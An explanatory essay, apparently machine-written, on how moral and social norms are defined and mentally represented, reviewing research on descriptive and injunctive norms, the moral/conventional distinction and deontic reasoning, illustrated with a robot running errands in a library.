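# How moral and social norms are structured in the human mind, and what this means for machine ethics

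## What a norm is and what it takes to have one in mind

Norms are the rules that tell people in a community what they should and should not do in a given situation. Some are moral, such as the rule against stealing, while others govern small matters, such as how loudly to talk or how close to stand to a stranger. Few are written down, yet people hold a great many and usually apply the right ones in the right place. Psychologists, philosophers and economists study how people do this. The answer also matters to machine ethics, the attempt to build machines whose own choices respect moral and social norms.

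Suppose someone sends a robot to a public library to fetch a book. The instructions give the title and the shelf, but they don't tell the robot to be quiet, to queue at the desk, or to leave readers' bags alone, even if one is in front of the shelf. A person on the same errand would do all of this without being told. That person has a norm representation for each rule, meaning something held internally that lets its owner know the norm, apply it and report it.

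### A working definition

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to do, or not to do, something in a given context, provided that enough people in the community (i) follow it and (ii) demand that others follow it too. A norm's prevalence is the share of people who follow it, and its normative demand is how strongly they require it of one another. The instruction may be a prescription ("queue here") or a prohibition ("do not touch the bags"), and the actions it covers can include omissions and mental acts.

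Prevalence and demand usually rise together, since people tend to follow a norm more when others demand it more strongly. But Malle and colleagues point out that when a community is changing, people may keep demanding something that fewer and fewer of them do. Almost everyone may also follow a norm that nobody demands very strongly, because they benefit from following it. A robot that had measured only prevalence or only demand could not safely infer the other.

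A norm differs from a preference because people require each other to follow it. Many people put milk in their coffee without requiring others to do so, but they do require each other to queue for coffee. Most readers in a library may choose seats by the window without requiring others to, and a robot that only counted how many people did each thing would find that pattern as regular as the queue at the desk. Habits are not norms either, for much the same reason. People brush their teeth every morning whether or not they expect others to, as Bicchieri (2006) notes in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society*.

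Values such as fairness and dignity are broader than norms and cover many actions across many contexts. For example, the norm "do not talk in the reading room" serves the value of respect for other readers. Laws differ from norms in their source of authority. Sripada and Stich (2012), in *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms*, count a rule as a norm only if it has force independently of any legal or social institution. Many norms are also laws, but they do not have to be. The law of theft forbids taking a reader's bag, while the norm also forbids moving it to another table or looking inside.

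### What people do and what they approve of

Social psychology has an older pair of terms for nearly the same division. In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) distinguished descriptive norms, meaning what most people do, from injunctive norms, meaning what most people approve or disapprove of. They argued that people follow descriptive norms because what others do is evidence of what is sensible, and injunctive norms because they expect reward or punishment. Either kind guides behaviour mainly when something draws attention to it.

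One experiment tested the idea in a hospital car park, where 139 people returning to their cars found a handbill under the windscreen wiper and no bin nearby. The experimenters had either cleaned the floor or strewn it with rubbish. On the way to their cars, some drivers passed a helper of the experimenters, posing as a stranger, who dropped a handbill. When the floor was dirty, 54% of the drivers who saw this littered, compared with 32% of those who did not see it. When the floor was clean, the effect reversed: 6% of those who saw it littered, compared with 14% of those who did not, which is hard to explain by imitation. Neither effect was statistically significant on its own, but the difference between the two effects was.

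A second experiment, with 358 visitors to an amusement park, found a similar dip in littering. When a single handbill lay on an otherwise clean path, 10% littered, compared with 18% when the path was spotless. Chance could explain that gap too. The dip now looks doubtful because, in a 2021 replication described in FORRT's textbook chapter *Social Norms*, even one piece of litter could lead people to drop their own, although the state of the surroundings again mattered.

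There is better evidence that the two kinds of norm can pull in opposite directions. Visitors were taking an estimated ton or more of fossil wood a month from Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park. For *Managing social norms for persuasive impact* (2006), Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues laid marked pieces along the paths and rotated four signs at the entrances. When the sign said that many past visitors had taken wood, and pictured three of them doing so, 7.92% of the pieces disappeared (19 of 240). When it asked visitors not to take any, 1.67% disappeared (5 of 300). Every condition had a sign, so the experiment compares the messages with each other but cannot show whether the worst of them led to more theft than no sign would have.

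Researchers use the word "norm" in different ways. Taking wood may have been common, which would make it a descriptive norm in Cialdini's vocabulary. But nobody demanded it of anyone, so it was not a norm by the definition of Malle and colleagues, which requires a behavior to be both common and demanded.

### Norms as expectations

Bicchieri builds the account from the beliefs and preferences of the people who follow the norm. Take a rule R, a type of situation S and a population P. R is a social norm in P if a large enough part of P meets two conditions:

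- they know that R exists and applies in situations of type S;
- they prefer to follow R in those situations, on condition that they believe enough others follow it (empirical expectations) and believe enough others expect them to follow it (normative expectations).

For some people, these expectations are enough to make them follow the norm. Others must also believe that somebody might reward or punish them. *Norm Dynamics* (Gelfand, Gavrilets and Nunn, 2023) matches empirical expectations with descriptive norms and normative expectations with injunctive norms. The match is loose, because Bicchieri's terms refer to what individuals believe about others, and those beliefs can be wrong.

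Suppose two readers each have a phone call to take, and their choices have the payoffs of Bicchieri's prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in which self-interest and joint benefit conflict. If both step outside, each gets 3. If both talk at their desks, each gets 1. If only one steps outside, that reader gets 0 and the other gets 4. A reader who cares only about these payoffs will talk at their desk whatever the other does, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0.

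Bicchieri's norm follower ranks the outcomes differently. The follower most prefers that both readers step outside, followed by both talking, talking while the other goes out, and finally going out while the other talks. The right choice therefore depends on what the other reader will do. A norm has turned a conflict into a coordination problem, in which quiet and noise are equally stable and each lasts as long as both readers expect it.

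Bicchieri's account doesn't require people to calculate. She offers it as a rational reconstruction and stresses that people often comply automatically when a situation brings a norm to mind. Their preference to comply depends on expecting others to do the same, but this comes to light only when the expectation fails. For example, someone who has always told the truth may discover among habitual liars that their honesty depended on other people's.

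### Hard cases

It seems that a norm can exist without ever being enforced. In a reading room where nobody has ever raised their voice, no librarian has had to hush anyone, but the readers would still demand quiet if someone began to shout. That seems to be enough for a norm. Some theorists make sanctions part of what a norm is, so they would have to say that this room has no norm of quiet. Malle and colleagues disagree with them, as does Bicchieri, who allows that people may never enforce a social norm. A robot that learned norms only from scoldings would never discover this one.

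Norms that most people privately reject are harder to explain. In the early 1970s, a researcher asked landlords in Oregon whether they would rent to an unmarried couple. All of them said yes, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would. Some may have said yes because it sounded good. If they were sincere, their answers show pluralistic ignorance, in which people misjudge what others think. Bicchieri suggests that it can sustain a norm that people dislike. For instance, many women may dislike wearing a veil but conform because each takes the others' compliance as a sign of religious conviction.

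On Bicchieri's account such a norm exists, because the conditions concern what people believe about one another. On the definition of Malle and colleagues, this is less clear. If people keep publicly criticising anyone who deviates, the demand exists whatever they privately think. If each of them only imagines the demand, condition (ii) fails, and the community has a common practice and a shared mistaken belief instead of a norm. This matters for a machine that learns by asking people, because "What should one do here?" and "What do people here expect?" may get different answers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), often only beliefs about what others expect affect behaviour.

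Some official rules are widely ignored. Bicchieri describes a culture in which the law forbids bribing officials and many people personally condemn it, yet bribery is widespread and tolerated. Under Malle and colleagues' definition, the ban is a law but not a norm, because too few people follow it or insist on it. Under Bicchieri's conditions, it could still be a norm that people don't currently follow, if enough of them would stop bribing once they expected others to stop. A similar case in the library would be a notice forbidding drinks above a table covered in coffee cups. A robot that took its norms from the notice would reprimand many people for a practice that is tolerated there.

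Conversely, a norm can exist even when nobody can be seen obeying it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported in 1972 that the Ik, a starving hunter-gatherer people, mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and earn a favour in return. They hunted alone to avoid having to share the catch. An observer would have seen little reciprocity, but Bicchieri argues that the Ik's secrecy makes no sense without a norm of reciprocity.

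### Knowing a norm and acting on it

A norm can exist in a community without a particular person knowing it, and a person can know it without complying. Malle and colleagues set fairly strict conditions for both knowing and complying. To represent a norm, a person must know that others follow it and that they demand it. To comply, the person must also try to do what the norm instructs because of those two facts. A tourist may have no idea that a library expects visitors to leave their coats at the door. A teenager who chats there all afternoon may know the norm of quiet well. A man asleep in an armchair and a robot with no loudspeaker are both silent, but neither is complying with that norm.

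Sripada and Stich propose that people have two innate mechanisms, one for acquiring norms and one for applying them. The first detects cues in other people's behaviour that a norm is in force, infers what the norm requires, and passes the result to the second. The second stores the rules, detects violations, and produces a motive to comply and a motive to punish those who do not. On this view, the mechanisms are innate but the rules come from culture, which would explain why every known society has norms while their content varies so much.

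Sripada and Stich's boldest claim is that people comply with norms and punish violations as ends in themselves, not only for any advantage they gain. Their main evidence comes from economic games. In a 2002 experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, 240 people played in groups of four. Each received 20 units of money and could keep them or invest them in a common project, which paid every member 0.4 units for each unit invested. If all four invested everything, each ended with 32, but a free-rider who invested nothing while the other three invested everything ended with 44.

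After each round, players could pay 1 unit to take 3 from someone else. Groups changed every round and players were anonymous, so punishers could not expect to gain from their targets' better behaviour later. Even so, 84.3% punished at least once in six rounds, and 34.3% did so five times or more. This is good evidence that people will pay to punish, but weaker evidence for a special norm mechanism, since plain anger at being cheated would produce the same figures, and Sripada and Stich themselves think anger is closely involved.

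This model differs from Bicchieri's on whether people comply with a norm for its own sake or because of what they expect from others. In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) ran online experiments with 14,034 English-speaking participants. In the basic version, 55–70% followed an arbitrary rule that cost them money, even though they were anonymous. The results give some support to both models. Molleman's interpretation, in the University of Amsterdam's *Why we follow rules even when no one's watching* (2025), is that people follow rules both because they sincerely believe the rules are legitimate and because they want to meet others' expectations. However, a rule that an experimenter has just made up has no community behind it, so the basic experiment measures respect for rules in general rather than compliance with norms.

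Other parts of the model are also disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) describes several rivals. Celia Heyes argues that children acquire explicit thinking in rules from their culture, through general-purpose learning. Evan Westra and Kristin Andrews suggest that some norms may not be represented in anyone's head and may instead emerge from repeated patterns of interaction. Sripada and Stich leave open what form the stored rules take. The model is most useful as a list of functions that something in the mind has to perform.

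### Five tests for a machine

A machine could do some of those jobs without the human motives. Malle and Scheutz (2015), in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, treat a system of norms as the prerequisite for the rest of moral competence, including judgement, decision and communication. They doubt that a robot needs to feel anything to decide well, provided it responds to the right information. It does need to hold its norms in a form it can use. Their work and the requirements that Malle and colleagues later set out suggest five tests, which the library robot would have to pass for each of its norms.

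1. The robot notices when the norm applies. Coming in from a noisy street, it lowers its volume at the reading room without a reminder.
2. The norm shapes what the robot does. If it can recite the rule about bags and then shoves one aside to reach the shelf, it fails.
3. It can handle conflicts and exceptions. When it sees smoke, it should break the silence.
4. It can state the norm. A reader who asks why it is standing still gets the answer that there is a queue.
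5. It can revise the norm. If the library turns one room over to group work, the robot stops whispering there and goes on whispering elsewhere.

People often fail the fourth test. Most adults, for example, keep a suitable distance from strangers but could not say what that distance is. Malle and colleagues still ask more of machines, for two reasons. First, a system that has learned only which action is best in a given setting cannot say whether the reason is a norm, a habit or mere convenience, and people who work alongside a robot will want an explanation when it surprises them. Second, such a system cannot recognise that two norms conflict, because it has no norms to compare.

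Stating a norm is also the easiest test to pass without having the norm. A robot could correctly state a norm about queuing while a different instruction, such as to keep two metres from any moving person, controls its movements. The statement shows that the robot has the norm only if that same norm is what makes it stay in the queue.

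## Do people sort norms into moral and conventional kinds?

The library's rules against food in the reading room and against taking things from readers' bags seem to differ in more than importance. If the librarian announces that food is fine today, most people will think they may eat, but most will still leave the bags alone even if the librarian permits taking from them. Many psychologists and philosophers explain this by dividing norms into moral ones, which hold everywhere, whatever the people in charge say, and conventional ones, which are local and open to change. A robot that could tell the two kinds apart could identify which rules a librarian can lift.

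### Turiel's task

The psychologist Elliot Turiel began testing for this moral/conventional distinction in the 1970s. Lawrence Kohlberg, who had taught Turiel, held that children up to about six see all rules alike and think an act wrong because adults punish it. Turiel suspected that small children already treat hitting differently from bad manners. The task that came out of this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes it, runs roughly as follows:

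1. The experimenter tells a short story in which someone breaks a rule. One child hits another, for example, or a child wears pyjamas to school.
2. The experimenter asks whether the act was wrong, and often how bad it was.
3. The next question is about authority. Would the act still be wrong if the teacher said there was no rule against it?
4. Then come other places and times. Would it be wrong at a school in another country, or long ago?
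5. Finally, the child explains why the act is wrong.

Children typically say that hitting would be wrong whatever the teacher said, and wrong at other schools too, because it hurts. They typically say that wearing pyjamas is wrong at their own school but would be fine if the teacher allowed it or at a school with no such rule. To explain why it is wrong, they cite rules, customs or what the teacher wants.

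Children begin to separate the two sorts of story at about three, and most do so by their fourth birthday. Sackris, in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, recounts Turiel's interview with a five-year-old boy, who said that hitting would be wrong even at a school that allowed it, but that children could go naked on warm days if the rules let them. These results were strong evidence against Kohlberg's view. *A commitment account of norm externalisation* describes a related study, in which children of four to six agreed that grapes are yummy only "for some people" but did not say the same about good and bad actions. However, that study compares morals with tastes, so it doesn't test whether children separate morals from conventions, such as a rule about pyjamas.

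### The claim in three parts

Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, broke down what researchers in Turiel's tradition had concluded. In outline:

- **Clustering.** The answers come in two packages. People who think that permission makes no difference to an act also tend to think it wrong elsewhere, rate it as serious, and explain it by harm, justice or rights.
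- **Content.** Acts that involve harm, injustice or a violation of rights bring out the moral package. Other breaches, such as those of rules that merely coordinate people, bring out the conventional one.
- **Culture.** Both regularities hold across cultures and appear early in life.

Many studies support these claims, and their participants ranged from three and a half years old to adulthood and came from many nationalities and religions. But nearly all the harmful acts in these studies were schoolyard ones, such as pulling hair or pushing someone off a swing. One researcher used such examples even with imprisoned murderers. The studies therefore cover only a small part of what adults regard as moral.

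Clustering has known exceptions. Orthodox Jewish children in the United States judged that no authority could lift certain religious rules, but did not think those rules applied to everyone. American students thought some disgusting table manners were wrong even with the host's permission, but not wrong everywhere. The philosopher Victor Kumar replies that a cluster can survive exceptions, which is fair because clustering is only a tendency. Still, a robot that had learned that a rule is local could not safely infer that somebody in charge can change it.

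### Offences without a victim

In 1987 the anthropologist Richard Shweder and colleagues compared how orthodox Hindus in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar and Christians and Jews in Chicago judged a list of actions. In one case, a son had a haircut and ate chicken the day after his father's death. In another, a widow ate fish two or three times a week. The Americans saw nothing wrong with either. The Indians thought both were serious and treated them as moral matters, as they did nearly everything else on the list.

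Turiel and two colleagues replied that the Indians did see victims. The Indians believed that the chicken would keep the father's soul from salvation, and that fish, as a "hot" food, would stir the widow's desires and lead her to offend her dead husband's spirit. If so, people in both places moralise harm and disagree only about what causes it. This is plausible for the chicken and the fish, but it makes the claim about content hard to test, because people can find a harmful consequence for almost any rule they care about.

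Jonathan Haidt and colleagues therefore asked people directly whether anyone had been hurt. Their stories included one about a family that ate its dog after a car killed it. People in Recife, a poor Brazilian city, moralised such acts more than people in Philadelphia did, though social class mattered much more than location. Turiel's side again made a good objection, that Haidt's team had asked whether the act deserved punishment and whether another country's custom could be acceptable, but not whether an authority could permit the act. People also punish breaches of convention, so asking about punishment doesn't separate moral norms from conventional ones.

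Two later studies by Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues, in 2016 and 2020, avoided both problems by asking participants about harm and keeping close to Turiel's questions. Participants still gave the moral pattern of answers for many acts they called harmless. The cross-cultural question is open, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but these studies are the best evidence so far that people can give moral answers even when they see no victim.

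Turiel had met the same difficulty in a 1991 study, in which a substantial number of American students judged incest wrong in every country and whatever the law. To explain why, they typically appealed to what is normal, natural or customary, not to harm. Turiel and colleagues decided not to call these judgements moral, partly as a matter of terminology. This protects the claim about content but makes it partly true by definition. In *Questioning origins*, Hufendiek (2025) argues that no neutral definition is available, and that deciding which norms count as moral brings in ethical assumptions.

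Shaun Nichols proposed instead that strong feeling produces the moral pattern. In one of his experiments, participants tended to say it would be wrong for a dinner guest to spit in his glass of water before drinking it, even if the hosts allowed it. Edward Royzman and colleagues repeated the experiment and asked whether the act affected anyone badly. Of their participants, 71% thought it affected the other guests, and these people were more likely to say the hosts' permission made no difference. Royzman (2011) reports that for a story about incest between siblings, perceived harm also predicted people's judgments better than bad feeling did.

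These results suggest a simpler view, that people accept a change to a convention only if nobody suffers from it. A host can allow elbows on the table but not spitting, although both concern manners. This view explains the answers about pyjamas and hitting without a list of moral norms. It does not explain why Berniūnas's participants gave moral answers about acts they considered harmless.

### Harm with permission

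If harm makes a norm independent of authority, then permission should not make a harmful act acceptable. Kelly and colleagues tested this online with 1,635 adults. Each participant read two versions of a scenario and said whether the act was OK in each version. In six of the nine scenarios, the versions differed in whether the law or a superior allowed the act.

| Harmful act | "OK" when allowed | "OK" when forbidden |
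|---|---|---|
| Physical abuse in military training | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| A teacher spanking a pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping a sailor | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing a prisoner | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

Permission made a clear difference every time. The date also affected judgments about whipping a drunken sailor. By Sackris's reading of the results, about 10% of participants accepted the whipping when the scenario was set in 2004, but more than 50% accepted it when the scenario was set 300 years earlier. Judgments about slavery varied little, with 11% accepting it in a scenario set in ancient Greece and Rome and 7% in one set in the American South.

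In four of the six scenarios in the table, most people still said no when the act was allowed. Kelly and colleagues showed that harm does not guarantee the moral pattern. They did not show that permission usually cancels a norm against harm. Their participants were volunteers, mostly from websites that list psychology studies. In most scenarios, the order of the two versions affected the answers.

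Critics have interpreted these answers differently. The philosopher Ben Fraser suggested that people may hold a fixed principle that harm is acceptable when a valuable enough end requires it. Three centuries ago, whipping may have been the only way to keep a lookout sober. If the army permits rough training, people may infer that the training is necessary. The permission would then be evidence about the facts and would not lift any norm. *Attacking The Moral/Conventional Distinction* points out that the sailor, the pupil and the prisoner have all done something wrong, and that rules about punishment may depend on authority even if rules about harming innocent people do not. *Deontological and Altruistic Guilt Feelings* suggests that people may have been excusing an officer who shared the beliefs of the time, without approving of the whipping.

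Quintelier and Fessler (2015), in *Confounds in Moral/Conventional Studies*, answer Fraser with an experiment. Both versions of the scenario were set in the present day, in international waters, with American sailors. On one ship everyone accepted whipping as a punishment, while on the other the custom was to withhold food. More participants accepted the whipping where it was customary, although it hurt just as much. This makes Fraser's explanation less likely, but it does not answer the point about punishment, since the sailor was still being whipped for being drunk on watch. The design also introduces a new problem, because a sailor who shares the crew's opinion of whipping has arguably agreed to it.

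Quintelier and Fessler also apply the criticism to Turiel's task. If a school drops its rule against hitting, a child may still imagine teachers who disapprove and a victim who never consented, whereas dropping a rule against pyjamas probably leaves nothing to object to. So hitting may seem wrong everywhere only because children imagine that it goes against custom everywhere. In the ship experiment, more people said that the wrongness of whipping depended on custom when the story described the custom more fully.

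Whether an act is harmful can also depend on a rule. A speed limit is conventional in that an authority can change it, but breaking it can kill someone. Where everyone keeps to 50 miles an hour, driving at 70 endangers people. Quintelier and Fessler argue that if the authorities raise the limit to 70 and put up signs, driving at 70 on the same road becomes acceptable, because other drivers know what to expect.

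### Difference of degree

In *Differentiating Social and Moral Norms in Perceived Internalization*, Deutchman and Yang (2026) asked why people follow norms. According to Bicchieri, what others do or expect affects whether people follow social norms, but not whether they follow moral norms. If so, people should have internalised moral norms more than social norms, meaning that they place more value on following them for its own sake.

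Each of the 535 participants, all from the United States, rated four prescriptions and four prohibitions from one of five domains: convention, harm, fairness, generosity or purity. On 100-point scales, they rated how much they would act by personal choice rather than because others expected it, how important each norm was, and how much an audience or common practice would influence them.

Harm norms were the most internalised overall, but the pattern differed between prescriptions and prohibitions. Among prescriptions, harm norms scored 9.5 points higher than conventions and 18 points higher than fairness norms on personal choice, but did not differ reliably from generosity or purity norms. People rated harm prescriptions no more important than conventional ones. Among prohibitions, harm norms scored 10.8 points higher than conventions on importance and about the same on personal choice.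 The influence of other people differed between domains only for prescriptions. That measure is weak because the researchers dropped half of its planned questions when the answers were inconsistent with one another.

Deutchman and Yang conclude that moral and social norms differ in degree rather than in kind. Their results fit that conclusion, but the study tests Turiel's claim only indirectly, since the three main measures did not cover whether permission would make it acceptable to break a norm. For example, someone may say "thank you" entirely by choice and still regard it as a local custom.

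In *No Fair!*, Yucel, Brence and Vaish (2026) showed thirty American four-year-olds videos of moral violations such as hitting, conventional ones such as wearing pyjamas to school, and unfair ones such as taking more chalk than another child. Whenever a child judged an act bad, a recorded voice asked whether it would be okay if the teacher said so. The children answered "not okay" 70% of the time for moral violations, 68% for unfair ones and 64% for conventional ones, with no reliable difference between the three kinds.

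The same children did rate moral violations as worse than the others, but they showed no sign of distinguishing rules a teacher can lift from rules a teacher cannot. A sample of thirty could easily miss a modest difference, and many older studies found a large one. Still, an earlier study by Yucel's group also did not find the distinction in four-year-olds.

Sackris would give up the distinction altogether, partly because brain research has found no area or process that serves moral judgement alone. This is a weak argument, since people can tell two kinds of thing apart without a brain area dedicated to either, as they do with coins and buttons. The evidence from psychopaths is more useful. In 1995 James Blair reported that ten psychopathic offenders, unlike ten other offenders, responded to moral and conventional violations in the same way. Many philosophers took this as a sign of damage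 to a specifically moral capacity. But when Eyal Aharoni and colleagues tested 109 offenders in 2012, overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they told the two kinds of violation apart.

### Sorting norms by subject

Moral foundations theory, which Haidt helped to develop, sorts moral concerns by what they are about. The original version lists five: harm and care, fairness, loyalty to the group, respect for authority, and purity. A later version lists six. According to the theory, these concerns evolved in response to problems that people have always faced, and they explain why liberals and conservatives disagree. The theory is a rival to Turiel's scheme because it counts impurity and disrespect for authority as moral matters even when there is no victim.

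Deutchman and Yang describe the evidence for exactly five moral foundations as mixed, though they think it supports some differences between harm, fairness and loyalty. *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, by contrast, suggests that perceived harm may underlie moral judgement in general, including the condemnation of pornography and of Harry Potter. The robot at the library could not use either theory to work out who may change a rule, because the rule's subject does not determine this.

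Moral foundations theory has also shaped how researchers test language models. According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), much of the work on models' morality uses questionnaires and stories built on the theory, while other tests draw on Kohlberg. These tests show which concerns affect a model's answers, but not whether the model would still treat hitting someone as wrong if a teacher allowed it. The review also cautions that the results do not imply stable moral beliefs. For example, performance on the Kohlberg test drops considerably when the language or the prompt changes.

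*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) describes training six simple classifiers on models' internal activity, each of which identified a direction that marks one moral foundation. The directions partly overlapped, with an average similarity of 0.26 on a measure where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Moral foundations theory predicts that the foundations fall into two sets, one protecting individuals and one binding groups together. The study found no evidence of this, but there were only ten possible ways to split the foundations, too few for the test to reach statistical significance.

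If a language model answered Turiel's questions about hitting and pyjamas correctly, that would be weak evidence that it distinguishes moral from conventional norms, because those examples are probably in its training text. A better test would use unfamiliar rules and vary who gives permission independently of who gets hurt.

### What a label would do for the robot

Suppose someone has labelled each of the robot's norms as moral or conventional. The robot arrives at the reading room with a sandwich for a reader and stops because of the rule against food. That rule is conventional, so when the librarian says the sandwich is fine, the robot goes in. Later the robot needs a pencil, and the librarian tells it to take one from the nearest bag. The robot refuses, because the rule against taking other people's things is moral and the librarian's permission doesn't cancel it.

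In both cases the label gives the right answer, and nobody had to list in advance every permission a librarian might give. But suppose the sandwich contains peanut butter and a reader at the next table has a severe nut allergy. The food rule is still conventional, but the librarian's permission is no longer enough. If people accept changes to conventions only when nobody suffers, the robot has to check for harm each time someone lifts a rule, however the rule is labelled.

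The label on the bag rule can also mislead the robot. The librarian can't waive the rule, but the bag's owner can, so the robot may take a pencil if the owner offers one. The librarian's words can still matter without cancelling the rule. If the librarian says that a bag is lost property and asks the robot to look inside for a name, the robot has learned something about the bag, which is Fraser's point about permission as evidence.

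The robot would be safer if it stored the answers to Turiel's questions separately for each norm: who can lift it, where it holds, and what it is for. The owner can lift the bag rule, which holds nearly everywhere and protects property and privacy. The librarian can lift the food rule, which holds in this room and protects the books. The robot could still use a moral/conventional label as a first guess about a rule that nobody has explained to it. If it is unsure of the label, it should assume that the librarian cannot lift the rule, since going without a pencil does less damage than stealing one.

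## Prescriptions, prohibitions, permissions and their strength

For each library rule, the robot now has a record of who can lift it, where it holds and what it is for. It also needs to know whether the rule is a prescription, a prohibition or a permission, such as "visitors may use the photocopier". Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with what people must and may do, has an operator for each:

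- O(A): action A is required.
- F(A): action A is forbidden.
- P(A): action A is permitted.

Textbooks often start with O and define the other two from it:

- F(A) = O(not A)
- P(A) = not O(not A)

Let A be an action, such as talking in the reading room. A is forbidden, written F(A), if people are required not to do it, and permitted, written P(A), if they are not required to refrain from it. P(A) is therefore equivalent to "not F(A)", so every action is either forbidden or permitted. Standard systems add that whatever is required is also permitted. Permitted actions therefore include both queueing, which visitors must do, and sitting by the window, which is optional, meaning that P(A) and P(not A) both hold.

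If the mind used these definitions, it would need only one kind of norm and negation. A robot's designer could then store every norm in the same format.

### Reasoning with "must" and "may"

*The Flexible Use of Deontic Mental Models* (Beller, 2003) proposes that people start from prohibitions, representing a requirement as a ban on omitting the action and treating anything not banned as allowed. If so, they should answer a question equally well whether it contains "must" or "may".

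Beller asked 33 students in Freiburg to imagine controlling the entrance to an open-air concert. One group learned that visitors needed a ticket, another that musicians could come in as well, and a third that visitors needed a ticket and must not carry weapons. Everyone answered six questions, each in two forms. For example, may someone without a ticket enter, and must that person stay out?

The form of the question made no reliable difference in any group. When a ticket was the only condition, 92% of answers fitted the rule that people may enter if and only if they have one. When weapons also mattered, 90.9% of answers about a ticket-holder were that it could not be decided whether the person may enter.

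With only eleven students in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between "must" and "may". The instructions also stated that the listed conditions were the only ones, which made it easy to treat any others as irrelevant. Still, people seem able to translate between the operators when they have the whole rule.

Anyone who gives a robot orders through a language model relies on the same translation. Beller's paired questions would make a good test for the model, because "you must stay out of the stacks" and "you may not enter the stacks" should lead to the same answers. The test should also cover actions, because a model could explain correctly what "do not enter" means and still plan a route through the stacks.

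### What "should" and "should not" demand

"Do not lie" means nearly the same as "tell the truth", but "do not steal" has no obvious positive version. Even when a prohibition can be translated into a prescription, people may treat the two differently. Janoff-Bulman, Sheikh and Hepp (2009), in *Proscriptive versus Prescriptive Morality*, argue that they depend on different motives. A person follows a prohibition by holding back an action to avoid a bad outcome, and follows a prescription by overcoming inertia to start an action that leads to a good one.

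They ran seven studies with American undergraduates. In the first, 94 students solved a maze by leading a mouse home. Some mazes had cheese by the mouse's home, some had an owl overhead, and some had neither. The students then wrote up to ten sentences about what people should or should not do to be moral. After the owl maze, 52% of the sentences were prohibitions, compared with 43% after the cheese maze and 41% after the plain maze. The threat made students think more of prohibitions, as predicted, but the reward did not make them think more of prescriptions.

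In the second study, 89 students listed either things they should do or things they should not do. The prohibitions, such as not lying, cheating, stealing or hurting others, were more concrete than the prescriptions, such as being honest, kind and respectful. On a scale of abstractness from 1 to 4, prohibitions scored 1.65 and prescriptions 2.56. It would be easier for a robot to check whether it is stealing than whether it is being considerate. Students also listed more prohibitions (7.6 on average) than prescriptions (6.5), although prohibitions come to mind less readily when people look at a particular scene.

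The last four studies presented the same twenty short scenarios to a different group of students each time. In a typical "should" scenario, Mary could give a homeless man two dollars for a night in a shelter. In a "should not" scenario, Sarah is in debt and is thinking of buying an expensive television.

| What students rated, from 1 to 9 | "Should" scenarios | "Should not" scenarios |
|---|---|---|
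| How strongly the person should act, or should not | 6.83 | 6.94 |
| How far the choice is a matter of personal preference | 6.85 | 6.17 |
| Approval of someone who goes against the norm | 4.36 | 3.55 |
| How moral someone is who follows the norm | 6.76 | 5.36 |

The students thought it about as important for Mary to give as for Sarah not to buy, but they saw giving as more a matter of choice. They disapproved more of people who broke prohibitions and gave more credit to people who followed prescriptions. In the last study, 77 students chose which of two people behaved more morally, one who resisted temptation out of duty or one who simply wanted to do the right thing. They chose the dutiful person 74% of the time for prohibitions and 44% of the time for prescriptions.

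Janoff-Bulman and colleagues use this difference to explain why people often blame harmful acts more than harmful omissions. A seller who lies about a car's defect has broken a prohibition, while one who keeps quiet about it has failed to follow a prescription to help the buyer.

It is less clear that the words "should" and "should not" produce the difference, because the scenarios also differ in subject. People might see giving to a stranger as more optional than avoiding debt, however the norms are phrased. *CAN Algorithm*, a paper on measuring moral decisions, reports a similar criticism of paired moral dilemmas. In a transplant dilemma, the "should not" version depends on a norm against harming people, while the "should" version depends on a norm of stopping others from doing harm.

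Some prescriptions are also very strict. Hardly anyone thinks that feeding one's baby is optional, and libraries require borrowers to return their books. Janoff-Bulman and colleagues accept that prescriptions are stricter when they come with a role, such as being a parent. Their results therefore describe a tendency among the norms that students think of as moral. A robot should not treat every prescription as negotiable.

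Janoff-Bulman and colleagues describe work by Kochanska and colleagues, who asked children at four ages between 14 and 45 months to tidy up toys and to leave an attractive toy alone. At every age, the children were better at leaving the toy alone than at tidying up. A child who was good at one task was not reliably good at the other later on, and fearful children did better only at leaving the toy alone. These results fit the idea of two separate motives, though tidying up also takes longer and is more work.

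Deutchman and Yang had planned to analyse prescriptions and prohibitions together, but separated them when a preliminary check found different patterns. For example, people rated harm norms 10.9 points more important than purity norms on a 100-point scale when the norms were prescriptions, but the gap was 0.2 points for prohibitions. The prescriptions and prohibitions again covered different behaviour, so these results don't show whether the wording or the content caused the difference.

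*Is Thou Shalt Not > Thou Shalt?* (2026), a conference abstract, notes that existing research has not clearly established whether prohibitions influence adults' behaviour more than prescriptions do. It announces a meta-analysis of experiments in which researchers observed real behaviour. All seven of the 2009 studies relied instead on what students wrote, rated or chose on paper.

### When no rule mentions the action

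No rule covers most of what a robot could do in a library, such as waiting beside the radiator or using the lift. The textbook definition is that an action is permitted if there is no requirement to refrain from it, but this helps only if the robot has the complete list of requirements. If the list is incomplete, the robot needs a default for actions the list doesn't cover.

The legal scholar John Mikhail describes two defaults for actions that no rule mentions. Natural liberty permits anything not explicitly forbidden, while residual prohibition forbids anything not explicitly permitted. Shaun Nichols and Jerry Gaus suggested in 2018 that people infer which default holds from the form of the rules they hear, by assuming that whoever teaches the rules knows them and tries to be informative.

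Suppose a library has twelve rooms. If two are closed to visitors, a helpful librarian will name those two, since listing the ten open ones would take longer. If only two are open, the librarian will name the open ones. So a visitor who hears "you may use the reading room and the map room" can infer that the other ten are closed.

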